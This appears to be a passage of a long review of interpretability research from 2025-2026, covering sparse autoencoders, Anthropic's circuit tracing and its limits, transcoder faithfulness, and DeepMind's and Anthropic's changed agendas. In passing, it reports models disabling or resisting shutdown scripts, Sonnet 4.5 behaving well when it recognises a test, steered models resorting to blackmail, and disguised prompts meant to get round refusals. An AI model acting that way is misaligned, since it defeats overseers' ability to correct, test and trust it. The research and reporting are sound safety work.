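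The team's later actions mostly fit this. It released a second, larger collection, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that fundamental research on tools like SAEs was no longer a priority. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders and tools that span several layers. Each SAE trained on a base model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, as the March post had recommended.

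Training such a collection takes known methods and a lot of computing power, so it doesn't contradict the decision to stop fundamental research. It fits less well with the opinion that the field had over-invested, since free SAEs for newer models encourage people to keep using them. The company's publicity was also more positive than its researchers had been. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* compares the collection to a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about", and credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling safety research on hallucination and on secrets a model knows.

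The team's work on probes followed more directly from its results. The March post had suggested that companies could already use linear probes to monitor deployed models with little compute. Some of its contributors then helped build the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues described in 2026. The simple linear probe's failures in that project suggest that the team had also been somewhat too enthusiastic about this baseline.

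### Known and unknown concepts

In June 2025, Peng and colleagues replied in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all concerned tasks that start with a known concept. In probing and steering, researchers choose a concept, such as harmful intent, and use a method to detect or produce it. In other tasks, the goal is to find the concept. A hospital might want to know what in its patients' notes predicts a poor outcome, or an auditor might want to know what biases a model's decisions, without having a list of candidates. Linear probes can't do this directly because they need labels. Peng and colleagues surveyed recent successes with SAEs and found that they involved discovering unknown concepts.

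The distinction is sound, and both sides already agreed on much of it. Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, had made a similar point in the discussion of the DeepMind post, arguing that unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something new. Nanda answered that people had hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. DeepMind had tested the last two. Nanda thought the first remained promising but was a weaker claim on its own.

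That claim also needs testing against baselines, which have tended to do well here too. Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to reproduce what they had found about flawed datasets with SAEs. But they noted that SAEs should keep one advantage, because a probe gives a single ranking dominated by the strongest pattern, while an SAE can separate several patterns of differing importance. Ready-made labels for public SAEs also save researchers a good deal of work.

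Marks described two more cases. In the first, auditors had to work out what was wrong with a model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. The second involved a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and learns to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had shown that a person could remove this bias without any data labelled by gender, by looking through the latents the classifier used and switching off those about gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones.

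Marks nevertheless thought that Peng's kind of task, finding what nobody had anticipated, might account for only about 35% of interpretability's value. Most of the rest would come from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For instance, a model may have learned to give the answer it represents as true, or the answer it predicts a human would believe. If the two answers match on every example people can check, labelled data can't distinguish them, and neither can a probe trained on that data. None of the studies DeepMind relied on tested SAEs in such a case.

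Another commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but inconsistent, and usually worse than a supervised method once a researcher knows what to look for. Marks agreed. On this view, the usefulness of SAEs depends on the task, and people who had expected a complete and accurate inventory of what a model knows had the most reason to revise their opinion.

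### Later attempts to rescue SAEs on known concepts

Some researchers did not accept that SAEs were bad at acting on known concepts. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025) reported success with a modified form of the unlearning method.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that the problem was the labels, which a language model had written, so they replaced them with tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each latent and each tag, such as "baseball", they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents that barely affected the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 with these latents scored close to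 the 0.615 that LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had averaged on AxBench, but prompting still did better.

However, the comparison favours SAEs. AxBench scores every method on the same full set of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAEs only on concepts for which they had already found a good latent. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well, but an SAE may not have a latent for the particular concept a user needs.

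Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, also improved steering by choosing latents better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how interpretable the latents were and how well they steered. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The team then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about its next token, which raised steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, though, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

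The steering worked, but people had wanted to use SAEs for it because they would understand what they were changing. If the latents that steer best are no more interpretable than the rest, an SAE is just one more source of steering vectors and has to be compared with sources that take less compute.

### The case against the whole field

On 15 May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), which used DeepMind's announcement in a much broader argument. They argued that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, had produced almost nothing of lasting use. They described a series of techniques that had first excited researchers and then disappointed them, most recently SAEs. They also argued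 that failure was to be expected, because a large model is a complex system stored in terabytes of numbers, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases where the risks often lie.

The article's two versions describe the announcement differently. The newsletter version says that Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". The version on the website of AI Frontiers, which published the article, says that Google DeepMind's researchers were deprioritising work on SAEs, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. Only the website version is accurate. The newsletter version makes it seem that a leading laboratory had already reached the article's conclusion.

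DeepMind's results support part of the argument. SAEs were the field's most popular tool, and a simple baseline had beaten them on a practical task. Some people close to the work also drew wider conclusions than those in the announcement. Conmy wrote in the exchange that the results had made him more pessimistic about interpretability in general, and that he had since done little mechanistic work. Marks argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. If he is right, every win for a probe is a sign that the task did not need interpretability, and the bad news applies to more than SAEs.

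But the experiments compared SAEs with other methods on predefined tasks. They did not test whether researchers can reverse-engineer a network, and they have no bearing on the claim that any explanation short enough to understand must omit the dangerous cases. The team was moving to other interpretability projects. Its earlier failure to explain how a model recalls facts about athletes would have been better evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because there the team had tried to work out a mechanism and given up.

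The results do not clearly support representation engineering either, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. This approach, which Hendrycks had helped to develop, works with patterns of activity across many neurons. The success of linear probes is consistent with it, as is the AxBench result for differences between average activations. But Wu and colleagues also tested linear artificial tomography, a technique from the original representation engineering paper. It detected concepts about as well as SAEs, with an AUROC of 0.712, and steered slightly worse, at 0.127. By the standard the article applied to SAEs, this technique also underperformed a simple baseline.

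## 2025: the limits Anthropic published with its circuit tracing method

On 27 March 2025, the day after Google DeepMind announced it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Anthropic published two papers that used a closely related technique. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to trace how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

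Both papers explained at length where the method fails. In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and added that the paper's examples were all successes. The estimate is rough, since they didn't define "satisfying" or say how they chose the prompts. But few teams report any failure rate for their own method, especially one this high.

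### How circuit tracing works

An SAE shows what an activation contains. To explain how a model computes something, researchers also need to know how one feature leads to another, and the MLP layers make this hard because their neurons respond nonlinearly. A transcoder gets around the problem by imitating the layer. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output, using only a few latents at a time. Circuit tracing then works as follows:

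1. **Train the transcoders.** Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.
2. **Swap them in.** The transcoder's output takes the place of each MLP layer's output. The result is called the replacement model.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run the original model on a prompt, record how far the transcoder's output is from the real output at each layer and token, and add the difference back as a constant. These constants are the error terms.
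4. **Hold attention fixed.** They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and treat them as given. They do the same with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps.
5. **Trace influence.** With everything else fixed, a latent's direct influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight. The total input to any latent is the sum of these influences.
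6. **Simplify the graph.** The attribution graph has a node for each active latent, prompt token, error term and likely output, and can have millions of connections. An automatic step cuts the nodes about tenfold, at a cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.
7. **Test it.** They change some of the latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

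One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used Texas as an intermediate step.

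### How closely the replacement matched the original

After step 2, before any correction, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The team had chosen prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. This result is for an 18-layer research model, whose transcoder had 10 million latents and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%, so its replacement model may have matched the original less often.

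After steps 3 and 4 the match is exact for that prompt, but only because the researchers have added back whatever was missing. The share of the graph that depends on error terms is a better guide. For one sample prompt, latents and prompt tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer all the way back to the prompt. Losses compound along a path, so two steps that each keep 80% together keep 64%.

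### Attention left unexplained

Because step 4 takes the attention patterns as given, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

In one, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku supplied "Sally", and the graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show that the model had picked that token because it followed "Aunt", which is the core of what an induction head does. Researchers had already explained this in small models with older methods, and the team acknowledged that its own method could be considered a regression here.

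In another example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and answered B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model worked out that 1945 was right. The team had to investigate separately to find three latents that seemed to mark correct answers.

The gap also affected one of the published successes. Haiku had to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. It wrote "BOMB", began to give instructions, and refused only when it started a new sentence. Latents for new sentences appeared to trigger the refusal. When the team switched them off, Haiku still refused if attention was kept fixed, but continued to comply if attention could change. The crucial step therefore seems to run through attention, which the graph could not show.

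### How an error term hides a step

An error term has outputs but no inputs, so tracing stops there. In an invented version of the Dallas example, the Dallas latent fires at 2 and has a weight of 2 to a Texas latent, which therefore fires at 4. The Texas latent has a weight of 1 to a latent for saying "Austin", and the Dallas latent has a direct weight of 0.5 to that same latent. If Haiku's transcoder had no Texas latent, an error term would supply the 4 that Texas contributes to the "Austin" latent, and tracing would find only the direct contribution of 1 from Dallas.

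| Input to the "Austin" latent | With a Texas latent | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for saying a capital | 3 | 3 |
| Dallas, directly | 1 | 1 |
| Texas, activated entirely by Dallas | 4 | none |
| Error term | none | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both graphs total 8 units and predict "Austin". In the first, Dallas accounts for 5 units, 4 of them through Texas. In the second, Dallas accounts for only 1, and half the input is unexplained. The second graph no longer shows the two-step reasoning, and what remains looks like a weak memorised link between Dallas and Austin. It would also be impossible to swap Texas for California, because there would be no Texas latent to change.

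In a real case that was much worse, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

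### Inactive latents and crowded graphs

A graph shows only active latents, but sometimes the model's output depends on a latent being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default. Latents for familiar names suppress them, so Haiku answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines ones about the made-up Michael Batkin. If a name is familiar but Haiku knows nothing else about the person, the same suppression can lead it to invent an answer. The graph doesn't show the cause, because the suppressed "can't answer" latents don't appear in it.

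The team found this mechanism by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. This works when researchers already suspect what is missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive latents to choose from. Needing a suspicion first also removes part of the method's main attraction, which was that researchers could explore a model without a hypothesis.

There are already too many active latents. Even after the automatic cuts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Many of the latents are also narrower than the concepts researchers care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a latent that fired on all of them, but found none. Smaller transcoders had more general latents but captured less of the model's computation.

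Grouping latents by hand makes the graphs readable, but it also makes them depend on the researchers' judgement. The simple diagrams in the papers show only the parts the team found most interesting, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour those parts explained. They left out necessary but dull components, such as latents that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. This is reasonable for a diagram, but it means nobody knows how complete the best-known results are.

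### Testing whether the mechanism is the same

A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's outputs, but it might compute them differently from the layer. Ameisen and colleagues call this the question of mechanistic faithfulness. They tested it by disturbing the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes could end up far off.

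In a more encouraging test, the team switched off each latent in turn over 20 prompts and compared the effect on other latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. But the test used fixed attention patterns, and the paper explains that direct effects between latents are then almost certain to match the graph, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced it, so only effects that go through further steps really test the graph.

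The team's other interventions were also fairly lenient tests of its explanations. It usually changed a whole group of latents at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. It often had to push latents well below zero, rather than just switch them off, to change the output. The clearest evidence comes from interventions that turn one sensible answer into another specific one, as when substituting California produced "Sacramento", because someone with only a vague explanation would be unlikely to predict the new answer.

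### Filling the gap in attention

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described the team's work on attention so far in an informal note, *Progress on Attention*. Their ambitious first attempt was to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a real one. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well and moved on to narrower experiments.

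The most useful of these was the multitoken transcoder, whose latents can carry information from one token to another by combining the original model's attention heads. When each latent was restricted to a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that the model spreads its computation across several heads. But this tool also uses the original attention patterns, so it shows what information moves and where without explaining why.

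A more direct attempt to break attention patterns into simple parts had also stalled. However many parts the team allowed, about a thousand accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and almost all of those were for induction. The reconstructed patterns were still not accurate enough. Jermyn and colleagues described explaining why models attend where they do as the main unsolved problem.

On 31 July, four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial answer. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by comparing one token's query with the other's key, and higher scores mean more attention. If the activation at each token is approximately a sum of latents, the score splits into contributions from pairs of latents:

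score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the strength of a latent on the query side, gⱼ is the strength of a latent on the key side, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on the head. The full formula also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors. If a latent for aunts fires at 2 on the second "Aunt", a latent for an aunt's name fires at 3 on "Sally", and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Researchers can list the largest contributions to see why the head attended where it did.

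The method at least partly explained both earlier failures. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team suppressed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally" in those heads alone, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to latents that marked a correct answer, and Haiku's choice changed when the team moved those latents to another option. But error terms still hid much of how the model had identified the correct answer.

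The team could also now discover when its guesses were wrong. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answered yes, and the researchers expected it to recall the banana's colour and compare that with yellow. They found no clear sign of this. Instead, some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed.

To make this progress, Kamath and colleagues gave up the main advantage of transcoders, which was that influence through the MLP layers was a simple multiplication. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through the attention heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To avoid this, they put SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crossed only one layer. Their method also explains each attention score separately, but tokens compete for attention, so a head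 may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low.

### Right answers by the wrong mechanism

A week later, Chris Olah published *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), an informal note on the danger that a transcoder computes its answers differently from the model. He acknowledged that he had underappreciated how much changed in 2024 when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what is in an activation, even if in awkward terms, but a transcoder is meant to show how the model computes something, and it can be wrong about that even when every output is right.

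Olah's toy model is a layer that takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs. Each number needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The layer treats every number separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them containing many zeros, learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognised p as a whole and wrote out the answer to it:

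contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the latent responds to the sum of the first three numbers minus 2.

- For p itself, the sum is 3, so the latent fires at 1 and writes 1, 1, 1. The answer is correct.
- For an input with a single 1 among the first three numbers, the sum is 1 and the latent stays silent. The ordinary latents deal with it.
- For (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), the sum is 2.9 and the latent writes 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The correct answer is 0.9, 1, 1.

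The last case reveals the false mechanism, because changing the first number affects three outputs, while in the real layer it affects only the first. Olah found that the ordinary latents for those three numbers had shifted so that they no longer fired on p, so only the memorising latent handled that input.

The sparsity penalty makes training favour this solution, because processing p faithfully uses three latents and memorising it uses one, with equally accurate results. A researcher couldn't detect the problem from the training loss, since the transcoder has a low error and few active latents. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

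Olah also tried to fix this by penalising the transcoder when its outputs responded to small input changes differently from the real layer's outputs. (The table of these responses is called the Jacobian.) The penalty removed the memorising latent, although some other latents remained slightly distorted. It may be harder to apply to a language model, because if the model overlaps its features, its responses include side effects of the overlap that a good explanation should leave out.

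The note doesn't show that Anthropic's transcoders had memorised anything in this way. Language models also memorise some of their training text, and a transcoder latent for a passage the model had memorised would be accurate. Olah also pointed out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model, because it has to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that have the same memory contents after each step are probably the same program.

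That reassurance is weaker for the cross-layer transcoders in the March papers, whose latents can write to many later layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible example. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed latents for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, while cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. The resulting graph was easier to read, but it was wrong if the model does work through that chain.

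A later study, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found the same fault in a toy model built from logical operations, where the researchers knew the true mechanism. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. If this tendency carries over to language models, a graph that shows a shortcut is weak evidence that the model uses one. The evidence for the Dallas result is stronger, because the graph showed an intermediate step even though the method may be biased towards leaving such steps out.

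### What the public announcement included

Most people who heard about this work probably did so through Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post for a general audience published on the same day as the papers. It describes the method's limitations in one paragraph. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding a single graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

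All of this is accurate, and more than many company announcements would include. But the post omits the estimate that the method worked on one prompt in four, the 50% match and the failure to explain attention. It also calls its examples striking without mentioning that they come from the minority of prompts where the method worked. Readers who see that the method captures "a fraction" of the computation would probably assume it gives a partial but useful picture of every prompt, but for most prompts the team had no satisfying picture at all.

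Several individual findings also lost a qualification on the way from the paper to the post.

| Finding | In the announcement | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Claude combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" | The two-step reasoning exists alongside a direct shortcut |
| Cosine of a large number, which Claude said it had calculated | "No evidence at all" of a calculation | The method is too incomplete to rule out a calculation it cannot see |
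| Rhyming poems | Claude plans many words ahead | Planned words appeared in about half of the poems studied |
| Checking models for hidden aims | Tracing a model's reasoning opens up new possibilities for auditing | The method would quite likely miss the computation that mattered |

The difference between the post and the paper is most serious for auditing. The post described the methods as needing "future refinement" before they could help identify worrying reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues went much further, warning against exaggerating the method's readiness and writing that a search that found nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe. Someone deciding how far to rely on such an audit would need to know that, but would have found it only in the paper.

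The post linked to both papers for details, and the one-in-four estimate is in the introduction to the second. So Anthropic was not hiding the limits, but a general reader would have overestimated the method's reliability.

A second announcement, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025), stated in parentheses that the graphs "partially" reveal a model's steps. It was also more useful to sceptics, because the tools let anyone test the method by making graphs for models with publicly available weights. Outsiders could still not check how often the method had worked on Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released. The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, and researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind, collaborated on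 further replications.

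## December 2025 to December 2026: two laboratories change their research agendas

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On 1 December 2025 it gave up the larger goal behind that work, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. DeepMind's researchers cited disappointment with past work as a major reason, while Anthropic's mostly cited new safety problems. Between the two December announcements, Anthropic also introduced a tool that describes activations in plain English and reported that the descriptions often contain false statements.

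### DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, both in their own team and elsewhere. SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the error is not just interference between overlapping features. Causal experiments are hard to interpret because when researchers switch off one component of a network, others can compensate. The behaviour that matters most now often involves long written reasoning and many steps of tool use, which existing methods handle badly.

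It seemed to the team that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers had made progress on the legible structure but very little on the messy rules, which the team was willing to leave unexplained. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had warned in 2023 that the unexplained part might contain whatever made a model more dangerous than its predecessor.

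The team criticized its own SAE research most. After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, it thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress with reconstruction error and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was lower but not zero. Anthropic had already acknowledged the lack of a good measure in October 2023. The team said it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, and far more from tests on real tasks, such as detecting harmful requests and removing knowledge from a model.

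The team also gave up a more general belief, that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods which only study its behaviour. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems but would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. Confusion may not explain such behaviour in every model, because Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

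Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answered, "In a strictly technical sense yes". Its real aim was to make advanced AI safe, and it did not think this required complete reverse-engineering. It still considered SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

### Proxy tasks

The team responded by tying each project to a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, which it called a North Star. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in powerful future systems, a proxy task might be to train a model to pursue a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know the goal to discover it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the team that it had moved closer to the North Star. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor proxy task by this standard.

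A proxy task is much like a downstream task, but the team wanted its link to a larger goal to be explicit, because a method can do well on a task that doesn't matter. The task can also be to test a simple prediction. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

People can become too good at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal it stands for. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore recommended regularly checking whether a task still tracked the goal.

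It also recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning or training a probe, and developing more complicated ones only when these failed. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task to test what they had found.

### A steering vector from one pair of prompts

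The post's main example came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the difference between Sonnet 4.5's activations on two contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it worked, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

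The DeepMind team reported that SAEs did not beat this vector, despite years of work intended partly to find cleaner directions for concepts. The team said that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against something as abstract as evaluation awareness. This failed prediction is more informative than another loss on a benchmark because it concerned a problem that a developer needed to solve. But the result covers only one model and one concept.

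The 8% also may not show how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not suspect a test. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as evaluation awareness, so changing it might cause the misbehaviour directly. DeepMind's team thought this unlikely but important to check.

The example supports simple methods better than it supports starting from a proxy task. Lindsey's project began when researchers asked what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and they noticed that it resorted to blackmail more often. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Trying to maximise the misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the researchers wanted to measure how often it happened. Suppressing evaluation awareness was too loose a target on its own, since many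 vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The DeepMind team reported all this in its post and attributed the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao argued that the goal was still viable and that researchers, including Gao's own group in recent work, were finding circuits that were simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model.

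Gao argued that understanding a mechanism is especially valuable when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 result is a good example. If the steered model misbehaves in 8% of cases, the vector either revealed an existing tendency or created one, and the misbehaviour looks the same either way. An account of how the vector produced it could settle the question, but it is unclear whether anyone can provide one for a large model. A commenter under Gao's post thought that full human understanding was unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all.

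Another objection, in a comment under the DeepMind post, was that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries around their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans that might pay off within ten years. (The DeepMind team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, with particular weight on the next two to five.)

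The team had anticipated this kind of objection and accepted that it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needed, but they expected researchers to do too much of it, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. The team wanted ambitious efforts to reverse-engineer networks to remain one bet among several, and to judge them by what they made possible on real tasks.

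Gao and the DeepMind team disagree mainly about this last condition. Gao counted simpler and more faithful circuits as progress in themselves. The DeepMind team would want someone to use such a circuit to make a surprising correct prediction, or to solve a problem that simpler methods could not. The team's experience with SAEs is a good reason for the condition, since it had learned little from the better scores of 2024. The condition could still be too strict for a method that becomes useful only when it is nearly complete.

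Neither programme was short of researchers. The DeepMind team found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. An online review of AI safety research estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse engineering and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The two groups overlap, and Gao, for example, is listed in both.

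Others took positions between or beyond these two. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that each side was right about something important and missed something else, and credited the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expressed confidence that researchers could build the tools for understandable frontier AI before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

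### Anthropic's priorities in 2024 and 2026

In January 2024, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their team had grown and would work in a wider range of directions, partly because of its recent results with dictionary learning. According to the same update, the team had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters, was studying whether features overlap across attention heads as they seem to across neurons, and had begun training networks to predict a layer's output from its input, an early form of the transcoder. The team addressed safety mainly by searching for latents relevant to it, and the examples it listed included violence, body language and conflict between people.

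The team already had doubts about the larger project. It noted that researchers had had little success in reverse-engineering MLP layers even in small real networks. It also left open whether the features it found were the model's own or "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

Almost three years later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described the team's old agenda as an attempt to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts and explaining how they interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrated on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while also doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

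Only one of the reasons for the change counts directly against the old agenda.

| Reason | Would it apply even if the old agenda had gone well? |
|---|---|
| A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult | No |
| Models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it catches less | Yes |
| Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why | Yes |
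| Developers need to predict how training will affect a model's alignment | Yes |
| Translating activations into text is proving feasible | Yes |

Fairly specific evidence supports the new safety needs. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted, which is a natural question for an interpretability team.

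These needs don't fully explain the change. A complete account of a model's mechanisms would help with all of them, so a team that expected to have one soon would have had a strong reason to continue. Anthropic's team chose work with a horizon of at most 18 months, which implies that it didn't expect the old agenda to produce one in that time. This is a weaker conclusion than that the agenda had failed, and it concerns the pace of research, unlike DeepMind's finding in March 2025 that a particular method performed worse than a linear probe.

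The update is a mild negative result. Lindsey's warning about the newer tools is more useful to anyone who relies on them. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

DeepMind's team thanked Lindsey, Ameisen and Batson, all of Anthropic's interpretability team, for feedback on drafts of its December 2025 post, and presented Lindsey's projects as examples of good pragmatic work. The two laboratories therefore did not reach their conclusions independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had.

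### How natural language autoencoders work

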